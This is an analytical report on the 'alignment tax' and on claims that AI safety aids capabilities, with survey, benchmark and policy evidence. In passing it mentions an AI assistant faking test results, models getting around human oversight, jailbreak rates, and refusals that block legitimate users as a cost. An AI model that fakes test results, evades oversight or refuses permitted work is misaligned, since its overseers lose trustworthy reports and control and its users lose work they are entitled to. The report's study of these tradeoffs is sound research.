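# Is it honest to present AI safety as serving capabilities when safety has costs?

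## The claim that AI safety serves capabilities

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or unintended behaviour. It includes training methods, tests before release, monitoring of systems in use, and decisions to delay a product or not to build it. Many people inside and outside the field have assumed that this work competes with progress, because staff and computing power used for safety are not used to make systems more powerful. Some companies, officials and advocates argue instead that safety makes AI more useful, more trusted and eventually more powerful, so anyone who wants the best AI should also want it to be safe. This report calls this argument the enabler frame.

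Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and researchers usually measure them by its success on tasks such as answering exam questions or repairing software. Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend, but speakers differ on which people they mean. A chatbot that readily helps a swindler write letters is aligned with its user but not with the public. Alignment is only one part of safety, which also includes measures that don't affect a model's aims, such as guarding its files against theft.

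The best-known alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. The cost of such work is usually called the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. That cost can be money, developers' time, additional computing or worse performance. The alignment tax is negative when the safety measure leaves the system more capable or cheaper than the alternative.

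### Early versions from OpenAI and the US government

OpenAI made an early version of this claim in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), which described its approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together and that it is "a false dichotomy to talk about them separately". As evidence, it said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

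That evidence supports the claim that capable models help safety research. It leaves open whether safety research makes models more capable, as the enabler frame requires. OpenAI also immediately qualified its slogan by adding that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to rise, a goal that makes sense only if developers can tell the two apart and advance one faster than the other. Elsewhere in the statement, it expected drawbacks: more caution than many users would like, possible limits on the growth of computing for new models, and coordination among developers to slow down at critical moments. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander skeptically compared the company to an oil firm that keeps pumping while promising to handle climate change superbly later. He wondered whether such a firm was lying and whether, if it was sincere,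 its profits would keep it waiting indefinitely for proof of a crisis.

The US government's version of the claim was based on trust. In May 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* presented the plans of the new US AI Safety Institute, a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing advanced models. The first principle was that beneficial AI depends on AI safety, which Raimondo summed up as "Safety fosters innovation". Slides from NIST (2024) for a talk that June by the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, give the full argument: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation."

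The argument is that a hospital or bank will not hand important work to a system it distrusts, that testing gives it grounds for trust, and that wider use brings in the money and experience from which new products come. Any of these links can fail. People sometimes trust untested products or use products they distrust. But the argument does not require the burden of safety to be small, and Raimondo did not present it as small. Her November 2024 speech to an international network of safety institutes, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, repeated the chain of reasoning almost word for word. She also said that developers should not release a system that governments cannot certify as safe, and that "unchecked market forces" do not always lead to good outcomes. As a further inducement to industry, she said that safety work now would help avoid overly burdensome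 regulation.

### AE Studio's "clean energy" essay

The fullest statement of the frame comes from AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research group. In September 2024, its *The case for a negative alignment tax* reported a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. AE Studio proposed that some techniques could make a system both safer and more capable than its unaligned counterpart. It called the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic", conceded that some choices between performance and alignment would remain, and listed safetywashing, the presentation of capability work as progress on safety, among its worries. Two months later, in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, the company argued that keeping AI from disempowering humanity is a conservative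 project in the most basic sense.

Two events in January 2025 then created an opportunity to make this claim. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, as City Journal (2025) recounted in its introduction to an interview with Judd Rosenblatt, the head of AE Studio. R1 rivalled the best American models, reportedly at a tiny fraction of their cost. The next day President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres.

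AE Studio posted *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* on LessWrong a month later, on 22 February. AE Studio wrote that the news had made Washington take advanced AI seriously, but had also made policymakers wary of pursuing safety at the expense of competitiveness. At the recent AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had changed the theme from "AI safety" to "AI opportunity", and David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, had praised the change as "bracing". AE Studio accepted Sacks's view that trying to halt or slow AI at that point would be like ordering the tides to stop. It wanted an argument for alignment that people with this view could accept.

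AE Studio compared alignment to clean power, which people dismissed for decades as an expensive luxury. Research, policy support and growing scale then brought the cost of solar power down from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and even buyers who don't care about the climate now choose it for its price. AE Studio gave the example of Georgetown, Texas, a conservative city that switched to renewable electricity in 2015 after a cost-benefit calculation. The company suggested that alignment could follow the same path and that RLHF already had. Researchers developed RLHF to make models less toxic and dangerous, and the leading laboratories now use it because a chatbot without it cannot compete.

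AE Studio also cited ten research papers from 2023 to 2025 in which, on its reading, a technique "often framed" as a safety measure improved performance as well. In one, a small add-on model corrects a larger model's answers, making them more helpful and less harmful. In another, trainers mark each step of a mathematical solution right or wrong, and the model solves more problems. On this basis, AE Studio proposed that government offer computing credits, grants or preference in contracts to companies that adopt good alignment methods, without penalising those that do not. It also proposed that government reserve a share of the computing it hosts or funds for "capability-friendly" alignment research, and wanted AI agents to do much of the research.

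AE Studio draws two conclusions of different strength from its ten papers. It first concedes that "no one claims every alignment technique will yield a 'negative tax'", and uses the papers only to dispute the blanket assumption that safety is always a drain. Ten favourable cases are plenty for that purpose, since a single sound counterexample refutes an "always". A few paragraphs later, however, its message for lawmakers is "No, on balance, alignment is not a cost". A hand-picked list of successes cannot support this, because a balance must also include the techniques that have costs. Even this list includes a technique with a small positive tax. One of the ten papers concerns a way of limiting the knowledge that a model loses through RLHF, and AE Studio itself sums up the outcome as "minimal loss".

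One reader on LessWrong asked whether officials could stop companies from collecting alignment subsidies for ordinary capability work. Another objected that the whole case depends on nobody building an unaligned superintelligence with present methods soon enough to matter.

### One essay, two titles

Three days after the LessWrong post, Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, published a second version on the company's own site. Most of it matches the first word for word, including the ten papers, the caveat about negative taxes and the line that alignment is "on balance" not a cost. The main differences are these:

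| | "Clean energy", 22 February 2025 | "Military-grade engineering", 25 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main analogy | Solar and wind power | The F-16 fighter, whose lightweight design military leaders at first thought naive |
| Example of falling cost | Solar power | Precision guidance for weapons |
| Model for incentives | Feed-in tariffs for solar | Defence procurement incentives for cybersecurity |
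| AI developers | "racing to build AGI" | "competing to build frontier AI" |
| RLHF, in the main text | A "[clearly imperfect]" alignment technique | "an alignment technique" |
| Conservatives | "right-leaning policymakers" | "us conservatives" |
| A pause | Footnote: a global pause may eventually become entirely plausible | Absent |
| Superintelligence | Footnote: methods like these are "highly unlikely to be sufficient" | Absent |

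Most of this is ordinary tailoring. A writer may pick fighter jets for one audience and solar panels for another without misleading either, and "us conservatives" may be accurate, since the second version carries Rosenblatt's name alone. Omitting the two footnotes is more serious because they marked the limits of the claim. LessWrong readers, many of whom already knew the problem, learned from them that the company did not expect such techniques to suffice for superintelligent systems and that more capable models can find new ways around human oversight, but readers of the military version did not. That version did keep a candid note that RLHF has "serious shortcomings" as an alignment technique.

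AE Studio has since changed its account of RLHF. On its website in late 2026, the company writes that RLHF and similar methods shape a model's behaviour but "don't align the model underneath". It now argues that lasting alignment will be the kind that also makes a model more capable, because further training would then favour it instead of removing it. This is a bolder form of the enabler frame, but it weakens the older one. RLHF was the essay's central example of commercially valuable alignment, and if RLHF does not reach the underlying model, its commercial success is poor evidence that deeper alignment would be commercially valuable too. The company also calls alignment a "national asset" and offers its research to defence and intelligence agencies. This gives it a financial interest in the message but does not bear on whether the message is true.

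### Four claims under one message

People who describe safety as an enabler make at least four different claims, some much stronger than others. OpenAI, Raimondo and AE Studio did not all make the same one.

The weakest claim is the overlap claim, that some safety measures also improve performance. A developer might say, "Training on human ratings made our chatbot less abusive and better at following instructions." One good example is enough to establish the claim, but the claim implies nothing about other safety measures.

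According to the precondition claim, people cannot have AI's large or lasting benefits unless the systems are safe. A supporter might say, for example, that no health service will leave diagnosis to AI for long if the AI is unreliable. The Commerce Department's principle that beneficial AI depends on AI safety is a version of this claim. The claim can be true even if safety has very high costs, just as an airline cannot last without maintenance and still pays heavily for it.

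The no-tradeoff claim is that a company that does all the safety work it ought to do will ship products just as good and just as soon as it would have otherwise. AE Studio's "on balance" line comes close to this claim. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also came close to it in September 2026, when he called the choice between speed and safe products "a false choice".

Finally, the market claim is that commercial incentives alone will produce enough safety. Someone making this claim might say, "Customers will abandon unsafe products, so competition will make the industry safe without new laws." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar argument the same month, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

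None of the other claims entails the market claim, though people easily move from them to it. If the overlap claim is true, companies have a reason to adopt the profitable safety measures but not the rest, which may include whatever would prevent the worst accidents. The precondition claim doesn't entail the market claim either. A lasting catch of fish depends on restraint, yet each boat gains by taking more. Similarly, the AI industry may depend on public trust while each company profits from releasing early and leaves the others to share the damage if something goes wrong. Raimondo's speech illustrates the difference, since she held that innovation needs safety but denied that markets could be left to supply it.

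The no-tradeoff claim looks closer to the market claim, because a company has little reason to refuse a measure that slows nothing down and weakens nothing, but it may also have little reason to adopt one. The measure can still cost money, the company may not know that it exists, and customers who cannot see the difference will not reward it. AE Studio, for example, expects alignment to become the competitive choice, but in the meantime it asks for grants and procurement preferences and complains that too many promising projects lack funds. Its solar analogy is similar, since by its own account policy support helped make clean power cheap. The market claim also does not depend on the no-tradeoff claim, since car buyers pay for good brakes even though they cost extra.

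Critics of the claim that AI safety serves capabilities make two charges, which require different evidence. The first is that the message is dishonest, because its speakers leave out costs they know about or let audiences believe there is no tradeoff when the evidence supports only some overlap. The second is that the message does harm by excusing a race between companies and weakening the case for a pause. It could do this even if it were entirely true and its speakers were sincere.

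## What an alignment tax is and when it can be negative

Anyone who accuses advocates of hiding the costs of safety has to say which costs they mean and what they are comparing them with. People have used "alignment tax" to mean several things. Wiktionary traces the term to a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano wanted a name for the cost he incurs "if I insist on alignment", which is the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is simply competent. He credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

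Yudkowsky had thought of the alignment tax mainly as time. In an essay that the Effective Altruism Forum dates to February 2017, he imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, both trying to build an AI far more intelligent than people. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, because engineers who don't know which part of a new machine will fail have to overbuild all of it. He also mentioned that NASA has produced almost bug-free software, at about a hundred times the usual cost per line.

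Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. Researchers can reduce it by finding safe methods that perform nearly as well as unsafe ones, or people can get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or negotiating agreements among them. In his map of the field, posted with the talk in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the tax applies only to alignment. In a comment there, the researcher Rohin Shah expected that coping with AI's effects on society would take extra work too. The alignment tax is therefore narrower than the whole cost of safety, and a company could eliminate it and still spend heavily on security or on monitoring misuse.

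### The kinds of cost

LessWrong's entry on alignment tax describes two extremes. With "No Tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "Max Tax", an aligned system loses all performance, so people must choose between unaligned AI and no AI. These extremes define a single scale, but a safety measure can reduce one disadvantage while increasing another.

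In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separated three taxes: lower performance, development effort, and the time between a model's initial training and its release. *Three kinds of competitiveness*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, similarly distinguishes performance, cost and date. The cost of running the system and the legitimate uses that a safeguard prevents are also worth counting. All the examples below come from Leike.

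| Kind of cost | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | The safe model does worse at some skill | The first version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, lost some skill at translation |
| Development effort | Staff, computing and payments to the people who rate answers | Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model beneath it |
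| Running cost | Each answer takes more computing | The model makes two attempts and keeps the better one |
| Delay | Customers wait longer for the product | OpenAI's first alignment training of GPT-3 took about nine months |
| Uses forgone | The system refuses or hinders legitimate tasks | OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with restrictions that got in the way of some honest users |

Leike proposed converting lost performance into the extra cost of running the model. If an aligned model needs two attempts at every task to match the unaligned one, it uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts, but only on a tenth of tasks, he puts the tax at 40%. By his own definition it should be 30%, because only three of the four attempts are extra. The conversion is useful because it puts a price on lost performance, but it works badly for tasks the model refuses,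 since a model that refuses to discuss a medicine will usually refuse again on the second attempt.

The tolerable tax depends on what the system is for. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, since its customers can easily switch. A laboratory that uses AI for alignment research could bear far more. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to 11% as much.

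### How the baseline decides the sign

Researchers who put a number on the tax usually measure task performance. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as the model's score before safety training minus its score afterwards:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests, and θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) before and after safety training. A positive result means the model has lost ability, and a negative result means it has gained some.

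The same paper describes one way safety training can cause a loss. The training changes the model's parameters in many small steps, each of which makes harmful answers less likely. Some steps also disturb parameters needed for other skills, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Sun and colleagues use a small set of general exercises to estimate which directions of change would affect those skills, then remove the part of each safety step that lies in those directions. To a first approximation, the remaining change improves safety and doesn't affect those skills. They regard this interference as one of several sources of the tax, which also include poorly chosen data and badly calibrated refusals.

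The formula's result depends on which model counts as "before". Developers first train a language model to predict text. The resulting base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Further training makes the model follow instructions. If that training does not also teach it to refuse harmful requests, the result is a helpful-only model. Developers often teach helpfulness and refusal together, so the public may never see a helpful-only version.

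Suppose a base model scores 40 on a test, a helpful-only model made from it scores 80, and a model trained to be both helpful and safe scores 76. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any real case.

| Baseline | Score before | Score of the safe model | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 76 | −36 (a gain) |
| Helpful-only model | 80 | 76 | +4 (a loss) |

If helpfulness training adds 40 points and safety training subtracts 4, a company can accurately report a gain of 36 points from "alignment training", but that total doesn't show that the safety training lowered the score.

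The right baseline depends on the question. A company deciding whether to teach its assistant to refuse dangerous requests should compare the resulting model with the helpful-only model, because it would never sell the base model as an assistant. Someone who asks whether alignment research has been commercially worthwhile may reasonably start from the base model, if nobody would otherwise have invented the training method. Researchers can also easily define one baseline and measure from another. Sun and colleagues define "before" as the pretrained model, but their experiments start from Qwen and Llama models already trained to follow instructions, so their results concern the alignment tax of adding more safety training to a finished assistant.

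Leike noticed the same problem in OpenAI's own evidence. Most of the company's customers preferred InstructGPT to a base model of similar size, which he counted as a strongly negative tax. He added that the comparison left out content restrictions, which might impose a positive tax when the model refuses legitimate requests.

### AE Studio's case for a negative tax

In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, AE Studio began by observing that GPT-4 was both far more useful and far more aligned than its base model, which AE Studio thought was the opposite of what the idea of a tax predicted. It then argued that a negative tax would be better than none, because competition will push even a careless developer to adopt a safety technique that makes its system more capable, but not one whose tax is zero.

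AE Studio suggested candidates for a negative alignment tax besides RLHF. One was to build AI systems that consider other people's welfare in their decisions, which might make them better at cooperation as well as safer. Another was to reward each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. AE Studio called OpenAI's o1 model the strongest evidence so far for the second idea, but a reader pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it trained o1 that way.

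In its most careful formulation, AE Studio described the tradeoff between safety and capability as a curve. With any given technology, a developer can choose a somewhat safer system or a somewhat more capable one. A new technique might move the whole curve outwards, so that a developer can have more of both than before, but the developer would still have to trade one against the other on the new curve.

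*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023), a blog post, explains why a restriction might improve a product. A base model can produce a huge range of text, most of it useless to a paying customer. Training rules out much of that range, and a larger share of what remains is useful. The post adds that nobody today would pay more for some abilities, such as planning billions of years ahead, so a developer loses practically nothing by blocking them. This argument is good for restrictions on unprofitable behaviour but much weaker where the dangerous ability is also the one customers want, as when an AI agent can work for days without anyone checking it.

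The post also argued that companies might bear a small positive tax, because a few large, slow companies would dominate the market and governments could make safety compulsory. It predicted that the race between Google and the alliance of Microsoft and OpenAI would quickly settle into a "cosy and slow oligopoly", but DeepSeek released R1 less than two years later.

### What the survey of researchers found

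AE Studio opened its case with its survey of alignment researchers, described in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). The survey team recruited nearly all of the roughly 125 respondents through LessWrong and promised a $40 donation for each eligible respondent. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, then predicted how the alignment community as a whole would see the same statements.

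Most respondents rejected the statement that capability work and alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals", and about 70% disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". Respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capability work.

One reader objected that both statements are extreme. "Some probability" could be one in a million, and two goals are mutually exclusive only if nobody can pursue both at all. A researcher who thinks safety usually slows development, sometimes by a lot, can reject both statements without contradiction.

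The objection is right, and Berg and colleagues' own interpretation of their survey supports it. They suggested that researchers think capability work is already moving so fast that alignment research will add little to it. That is a reason not to worry about side effects, but it doesn't bear on whether safety improves performance. About two-thirds of the respondents also seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. The survey is decent evidence that these researchers reject a taboo on work that might advance capabilities, but it doesn't show that they think the tax is negative.

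### Can the tax be less than zero?

The reader who replied in most detail to AE Studio's post agreed that safety and capabilities often advance together but denied that the tax can be negative. If a safety technique improves performance, a developer can keep the part that helps and drop the rest. With RLHF, for example, a company could tell its raters to reward helpful answers and ignore harmlessness. The reader doubted that this would make the model less capable and thought it would probably help. In the invented example, the company would end up with the helpful-only model, which scores 80 points. On this view, the lowest possible tax is zero, when the safety part doesn't reduce performance.

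There is a simple mathematical reason behind this. Let X be all the designs a developer could build, S the safe ones among them, and f(x) the performance of a design x. Every safe design is also one of the possible designs, so

$$\max_{x \in S} f(x) \le \max_{x \in X} f(x)$$

The best safe design can equal the best design overall but cannot beat it. This rules out a negative alignment tax only if the developer can find the best design and can remove the safety part without extra work, and real developers often can't do either. They may find a better design only because they were looking for a safe one. People who rate answers without special instructions will probably reward decency along with helpfulness, and separating the two takes extra work. The safer model might therefore take less work to create, even if its refusals make it less useful afterwards.

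AE Studio replied that some techniques can serve either safety or performance, depending on how a developer applies them. The reader's example was an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Such an agent can check whether the action will work, and also checking whether it is ethical takes slightly longer. AE Studio said other techniques inherently improve both, and that RLHF is the best example. The company thought it "might be a stretch" to count refusals as a lost capability, since the differences between GPT-4 and its base model go far beyond refusals.

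That answer uses the base model for comparison, but the objection was about the helpful-only model. RLHF can account for most of GPT-4's usefulness even if its safety part makes the model slightly less useful. To show a negative tax relative to the helpful-only model, AE Studio would need a case where removing the safety part makes the system worse. Such cases may exist. For example, a programming assistant that never fakes its test results is both safer and better at its job than one that sometimes does. But RLHF as a whole is not such a case unless the comparison isolates its safety part.

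Another reader said that if 90% of alignment methods paid for themselves and 10% did not, they would still speak of an alignment tax and ignore the 90%, since companies would adopt those anyway. This reader also wanted to count what else the money could buy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that spending a million dollars on a safety technique raises a model's score by 2 points, while spending it on ordinary development would raise the score by 5. The safety technique improves the model, but this reader would still count the 3-point difference as a tax. AE Studio worried that this was becoming a dispute about definitions, but replied that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. That could be true of particular techniques, but only a comparison of budgets could establish it.

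A harsher critic argued that RLHF makes alignment worse by teaching models to avoid only the bad behaviour that people can recognise, which hides the remaining failures from researchers. On this view, RLHF's commercial success harms alignment. AE Studio conceded that RLHF has limits but thought the critic's claim was false of current models because, without RLHF, they would tell anyone how to make anthrax. Both may be right, since a method can reduce misuse today while giving researchers little insight into what a future system is trying to do.

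### Three quantities that share a name

One commenter thought that much of the disagreement came from putting three different quantities under the name "alignment tax". The names here are new, but the quantities are the commenter's:

- The minimum gap is how much harder it is to build the easiest friendly AI than the easiest dangerous one. Both are AIs powerful enough to transform the world.
- The expected gap compares the systems people are likely to build. It is how much harder the task is likely to be if the result is friendly than if it may be either friendly or dangerous.
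- The research drag is the average amount by which effort spent on alignment makes AI less capable or useful.

The research drag can be negative while both gaps are positive. Suppose the easiest dangerous system would take 10 years to build and the easiest friendly one 14, so the minimum gap is 4 years. Not every project will find the easiest route, so suppose also that projects take 12 years on average and those that end in a friendly system take 17, which makes the expected gap 5 years. Now alignment researchers discover a training method that makes every sort of AI easier to build and takes 2 years off all four figures. The research drag is negative because alignment work has sped AI up. The minimum gap is still 4 years (12 minus 8) and the expected gap is still 5 (15 minus 10), but the dangerous system arrives 2 years sooner.

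The commenter therefore called it "way too hasty" to treat a negative research drag as good news. AE Studio accepted the distinction and said it was celebrating only techniques so good that anyone who wants the most capable AI would choose them over equally powerful methods without the safety benefit, not every capability gain from alignment research. In the example, such a technique would have to make the friendly system faster to develop than the dangerous one, perhaps taking 9 years compared with 10.

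This hope is coherent, but RLHF gives it little support. The critic of RLHF pointed out that people can use the method to train a program that removes spam or one that writes it, and that writing spam is probably easier. A method that helps both sides can make the research drag negative without narrowing either gap.

### Settings that always cost something

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that any advanced AI will involve some tradeoffs between safety and capability, however good the underlying technique. He compared them to a dial with "more safe but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other. One of his examples is testing before release. Some testing makes a product better, because developers learn what is going wrong. Beyond the amount that is best for capabilities, each additional week of testing uses staff and computing that could have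 gone into the next model. If those weeks also catch rare dangers, the developer has to choose between more safety and faster progress on capabilities.

Byrnes gave other examples. An AI that waits for people to understand and approve its plans is slower than one that acts at once. An AI with money, extra computers and unrestricted internet access can accomplish more, but it will also do more damage if its alignment fails. And an AI that interprets laws and customs cautiously will sometimes pass up a very good action.

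This argument is compatible with AE Studio's curve. A better technique can make the system both safer and more capable at every setting, but the developer still has to pick a setting. The argument does rule out a future in which safety never requires a tradeoff at the margin.

Byrnes wanted researchers to ask how large the tax is, rather than reject every approach that has such a dial. If there are things a safe AI could never do, he also wanted them to ask whether it would still be capable enough to help with safety research. He expected some ambitious or desperate people to choose the dangerous setting, so he wanted low taxes and some form of coordination or law. One reader replied that "the lower the better" was the wrong standard, because regulators need settings they can inspect and enforce, whether or not the tax is low. Byrnes agreed that inspection matters and added the point to his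 article, but maintained that more people will always accept a tax of 0.1% than one of 80%.

### A tax that changes with capability

Two October 2024 posts from the reading list in LessWrong's entry treat the tax as a function of capability, rather than as the single number per system used so far. For each level of capability, the function gives the investment in safety needed to keep the risk acceptable, as a share of the investment in capability. A 10% tax then means spending ten dollars on safety for every hundred spent on capability.

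Different problems produce different tax curves. Engineers solved the problem of noisy communication lines with error-correcting codes, which they can reuse with very little overhead, so the tax falls towards zero as the technology grows. Computer security has no such solution, because each advance gives attackers new openings and defenders have to keep responding. Many problems lie in between, with a tax that peaks while people search for a solution and then falls to a smaller, permanent level. The curve also depends on how much risk people accept, since a lower tolerance requires more safety effort at every level. The author guesses that the tax for AI will peak when systems are mildly to moderately more intelligent than people.

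If that is right, the tax will be highest on future systems, even if it is low or negative on today's chatbots. Existing evidence doesn't settle whether the tax will rise or fall. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a 2022 passage in which Anthropic reported that smaller models lost capability through alignment training while larger ones gained it. That trend supports AE Studio's view. But Leike expected current methods to stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and a new method would bring its own tax.

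### Which taxes the four claims deny

The overlap claim is that some safety measures also improve performance. It conflicts only with the view that every safety measure has a performance tax. RLHF is enough to support the claim when the comparison is with a base model, and measures that make a system more reliable may also support it when the comparison is with a helpful-only model. The claim can be true however large the delay, the development effort and both of the commenter's gaps are.

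The precondition claim denies none of these taxes, since it is a reason to pay them however high they are.

The no-tradeoff claim is much stronger. If safety as a whole doesn't reduce performance or speed, the taxes on performance and delay must be zero or negative for the full set of measures a developer ought to adopt, and the developer must not have to give up valuable uses. The claim still allows for spending on staff and computing, as long as this doesn't slow the product down. For advanced AI, it also requires that a friendly system take no longer to build than a dangerous one. Byrnes's dials count directly against the claim, because more testing can only slow down a developer who has already done the amount that is best for the product.

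Someone who makes the market claim can accept that every tax in this section exists, because the claim is only that no agreement or law is needed to make companies bear them.

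## How safety training changes model performance

Researchers have measured the alignment tax since at least 2022, when OpenAI found that RLHF had lowered InstructGPT's scores on some standard language tests. OpenAI reduced the loss by mixing in pretraining data, so the model kept training to predict ordinary text while it learned from human ratings. This was meant to preserve old skills while teaching new behaviour. As Young notes in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026), OpenAI described the regressions as "minimal". But Sun and colleagues point out that the extra text requires more computing and that developers have to work out how much to include.

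Anthropic found in the same year that alignment training hurt small models and helped large ones, but the large models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved only when researchers asked questions without first showing them worked examples. With examples, scores stayed about the same. This suggests that the training mainly taught the large models what a questioner wants, which a base model has to infer from examples. That makes a model more useful, but Anthropic compared the trained models with base models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of teaching a model to refuse.

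In 2024, Lin and colleagues compared several ways to limit the loss of skill from RLHF and got the best results from model averaging. A developer averages each parameter of the original model with the same parameter after RLHF. Giving more weight to the original model recovers more of the lost skill but gives up more of the alignment.

### Reasoning models and refusal training

Much larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that safety training damaged these models' reasoning, which they called the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retested Huang's training data on s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The data consist of about a thousand examples in which a model gives a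 short, fixed piece of reasoning and then refuses.

Xie and colleagues suspected that the main problem was the unfamiliar writing and reasoning in safety examples, rather than the refusals themselves. Developers usually take these examples from a stronger model or from human writers. A model that trains on them has to imitate that style, and the new habits may carry over to mathematics. To test this, the researchers asked s1.1-7B to put each example into its own words, and kept the original wherever the new version rambled or commented on the task instead of doing it. Then they trained the model on the reworded set.

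| Score (%) | Before safety training | Original examples | Reworded examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 39.9 | 25.8 | 37.9 |
| Advanced mathematics (MATH-500) | 81.4 | 10.2 | 65.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.0 | 26.6 | 71.1 |
| Exam questions in 14 subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 28.7 | 11.5 | 20.1 |
| Average of the four | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 38.3 | 99.5 | 96.3 |

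Rewording the examples recovered about three-quarters of the lost reasoning performance, leaving a loss of 9 points, and lowered safety by about 3 points. A 32-billion-parameter model in the same family fell from 68.4 to 47.0 on slightly different tests and recovered to 60.1 with reworded examples. However, it then responded safely to 82.0% of one set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model out of its safety training), compared with 91.6% after training on the original examples.

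The effect of safety training also depends on the examples used. After training on STAR-1, whose examples show a model reasoning about a safety policy before it responds, s1.1-7B averaged 40.7 on the reasoning tests, more than twice its average after training on Huang's data. The two versions gave safe responses at almost the same rate (98.4% with STAR-1). On a separate test, though, the STAR-1 version gave harmful answers 17.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the version trained on Huang's data. A single figure for how much reasoning performance this model loses to safety training would therefore mean little unless the training data and the safety test were also given.

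Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600. When they kept the total at 600 and replaced original examples with reworded ones, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both series support their explanation, but each includes a model trained on 600 original examples, and these two models scored 16.4% and 29.0%. This gap suggests that the results vary considerably from run to run.

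One variant seemed to avoid any loss in reasoning performance. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and left the model's own unchanged. With reworded examples, the model averaged 59.2 on the reasoning tests, slightly above its starting point, and gave safe responses 98.7% of the time. This is the best evidence in the paper that safety training need not reduce reasoning scores. The experiment needs repeating, because the same method with the original examples left all three main safety scores exactly the same, as if the training had not worked.

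The tradeoff also appears when models are trained for capability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary chat model that s1.1-7B was trained from, gave safe responses 82.8% of the time. After the training that turned it into a reasoning model, it was better at mathematics but gave safe responses only 38.3% of the time.

### The same training on two models

The damage also differs between models that receive the same training. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) first trained base models from the Qwen and Llama families on ordinary dialogues. They then added one layer to each model and trained only that layer, using pairs of answers ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The finished system combines predictions made with and without the added layer, at an adjustable strength. A strength of 0 ignores the layer, 1 applies it as trained, and 2 doubles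 the difference it makes.

The researchers then tested the models on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt a model to repeat popular falsehoods.

| Strength of alignment | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.22 | 56.37 | 57.01 | 54.29 |
| 0.5 | 77.75 | 57.26 | 60.05 | 54.83 |
| 1 | 72.71 | 58.44 | 60.65 | 56.90 |
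| 1.5 | 68.99 | 59.59 | 57.92 | 59.98 |
| 2 | 65.50 | 61.05 | 54.74 | 61.07 |

Qwen's school mathematics score fell from 82.22 to 65.50 at twice the trained strength. At normal strength, it fell 9.5 points while Llama's rose 3.6, though both models were trained on the same preference data. Zhu and colleagues describe the decline in reasoning as slight. That fits Qwen's 1-point loss at normal strength on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but not its 9.5-point loss in school mathematics. They don't explain why the two models differ. Qwen may have had more to lose, since it began 25 points ahead of Llama.

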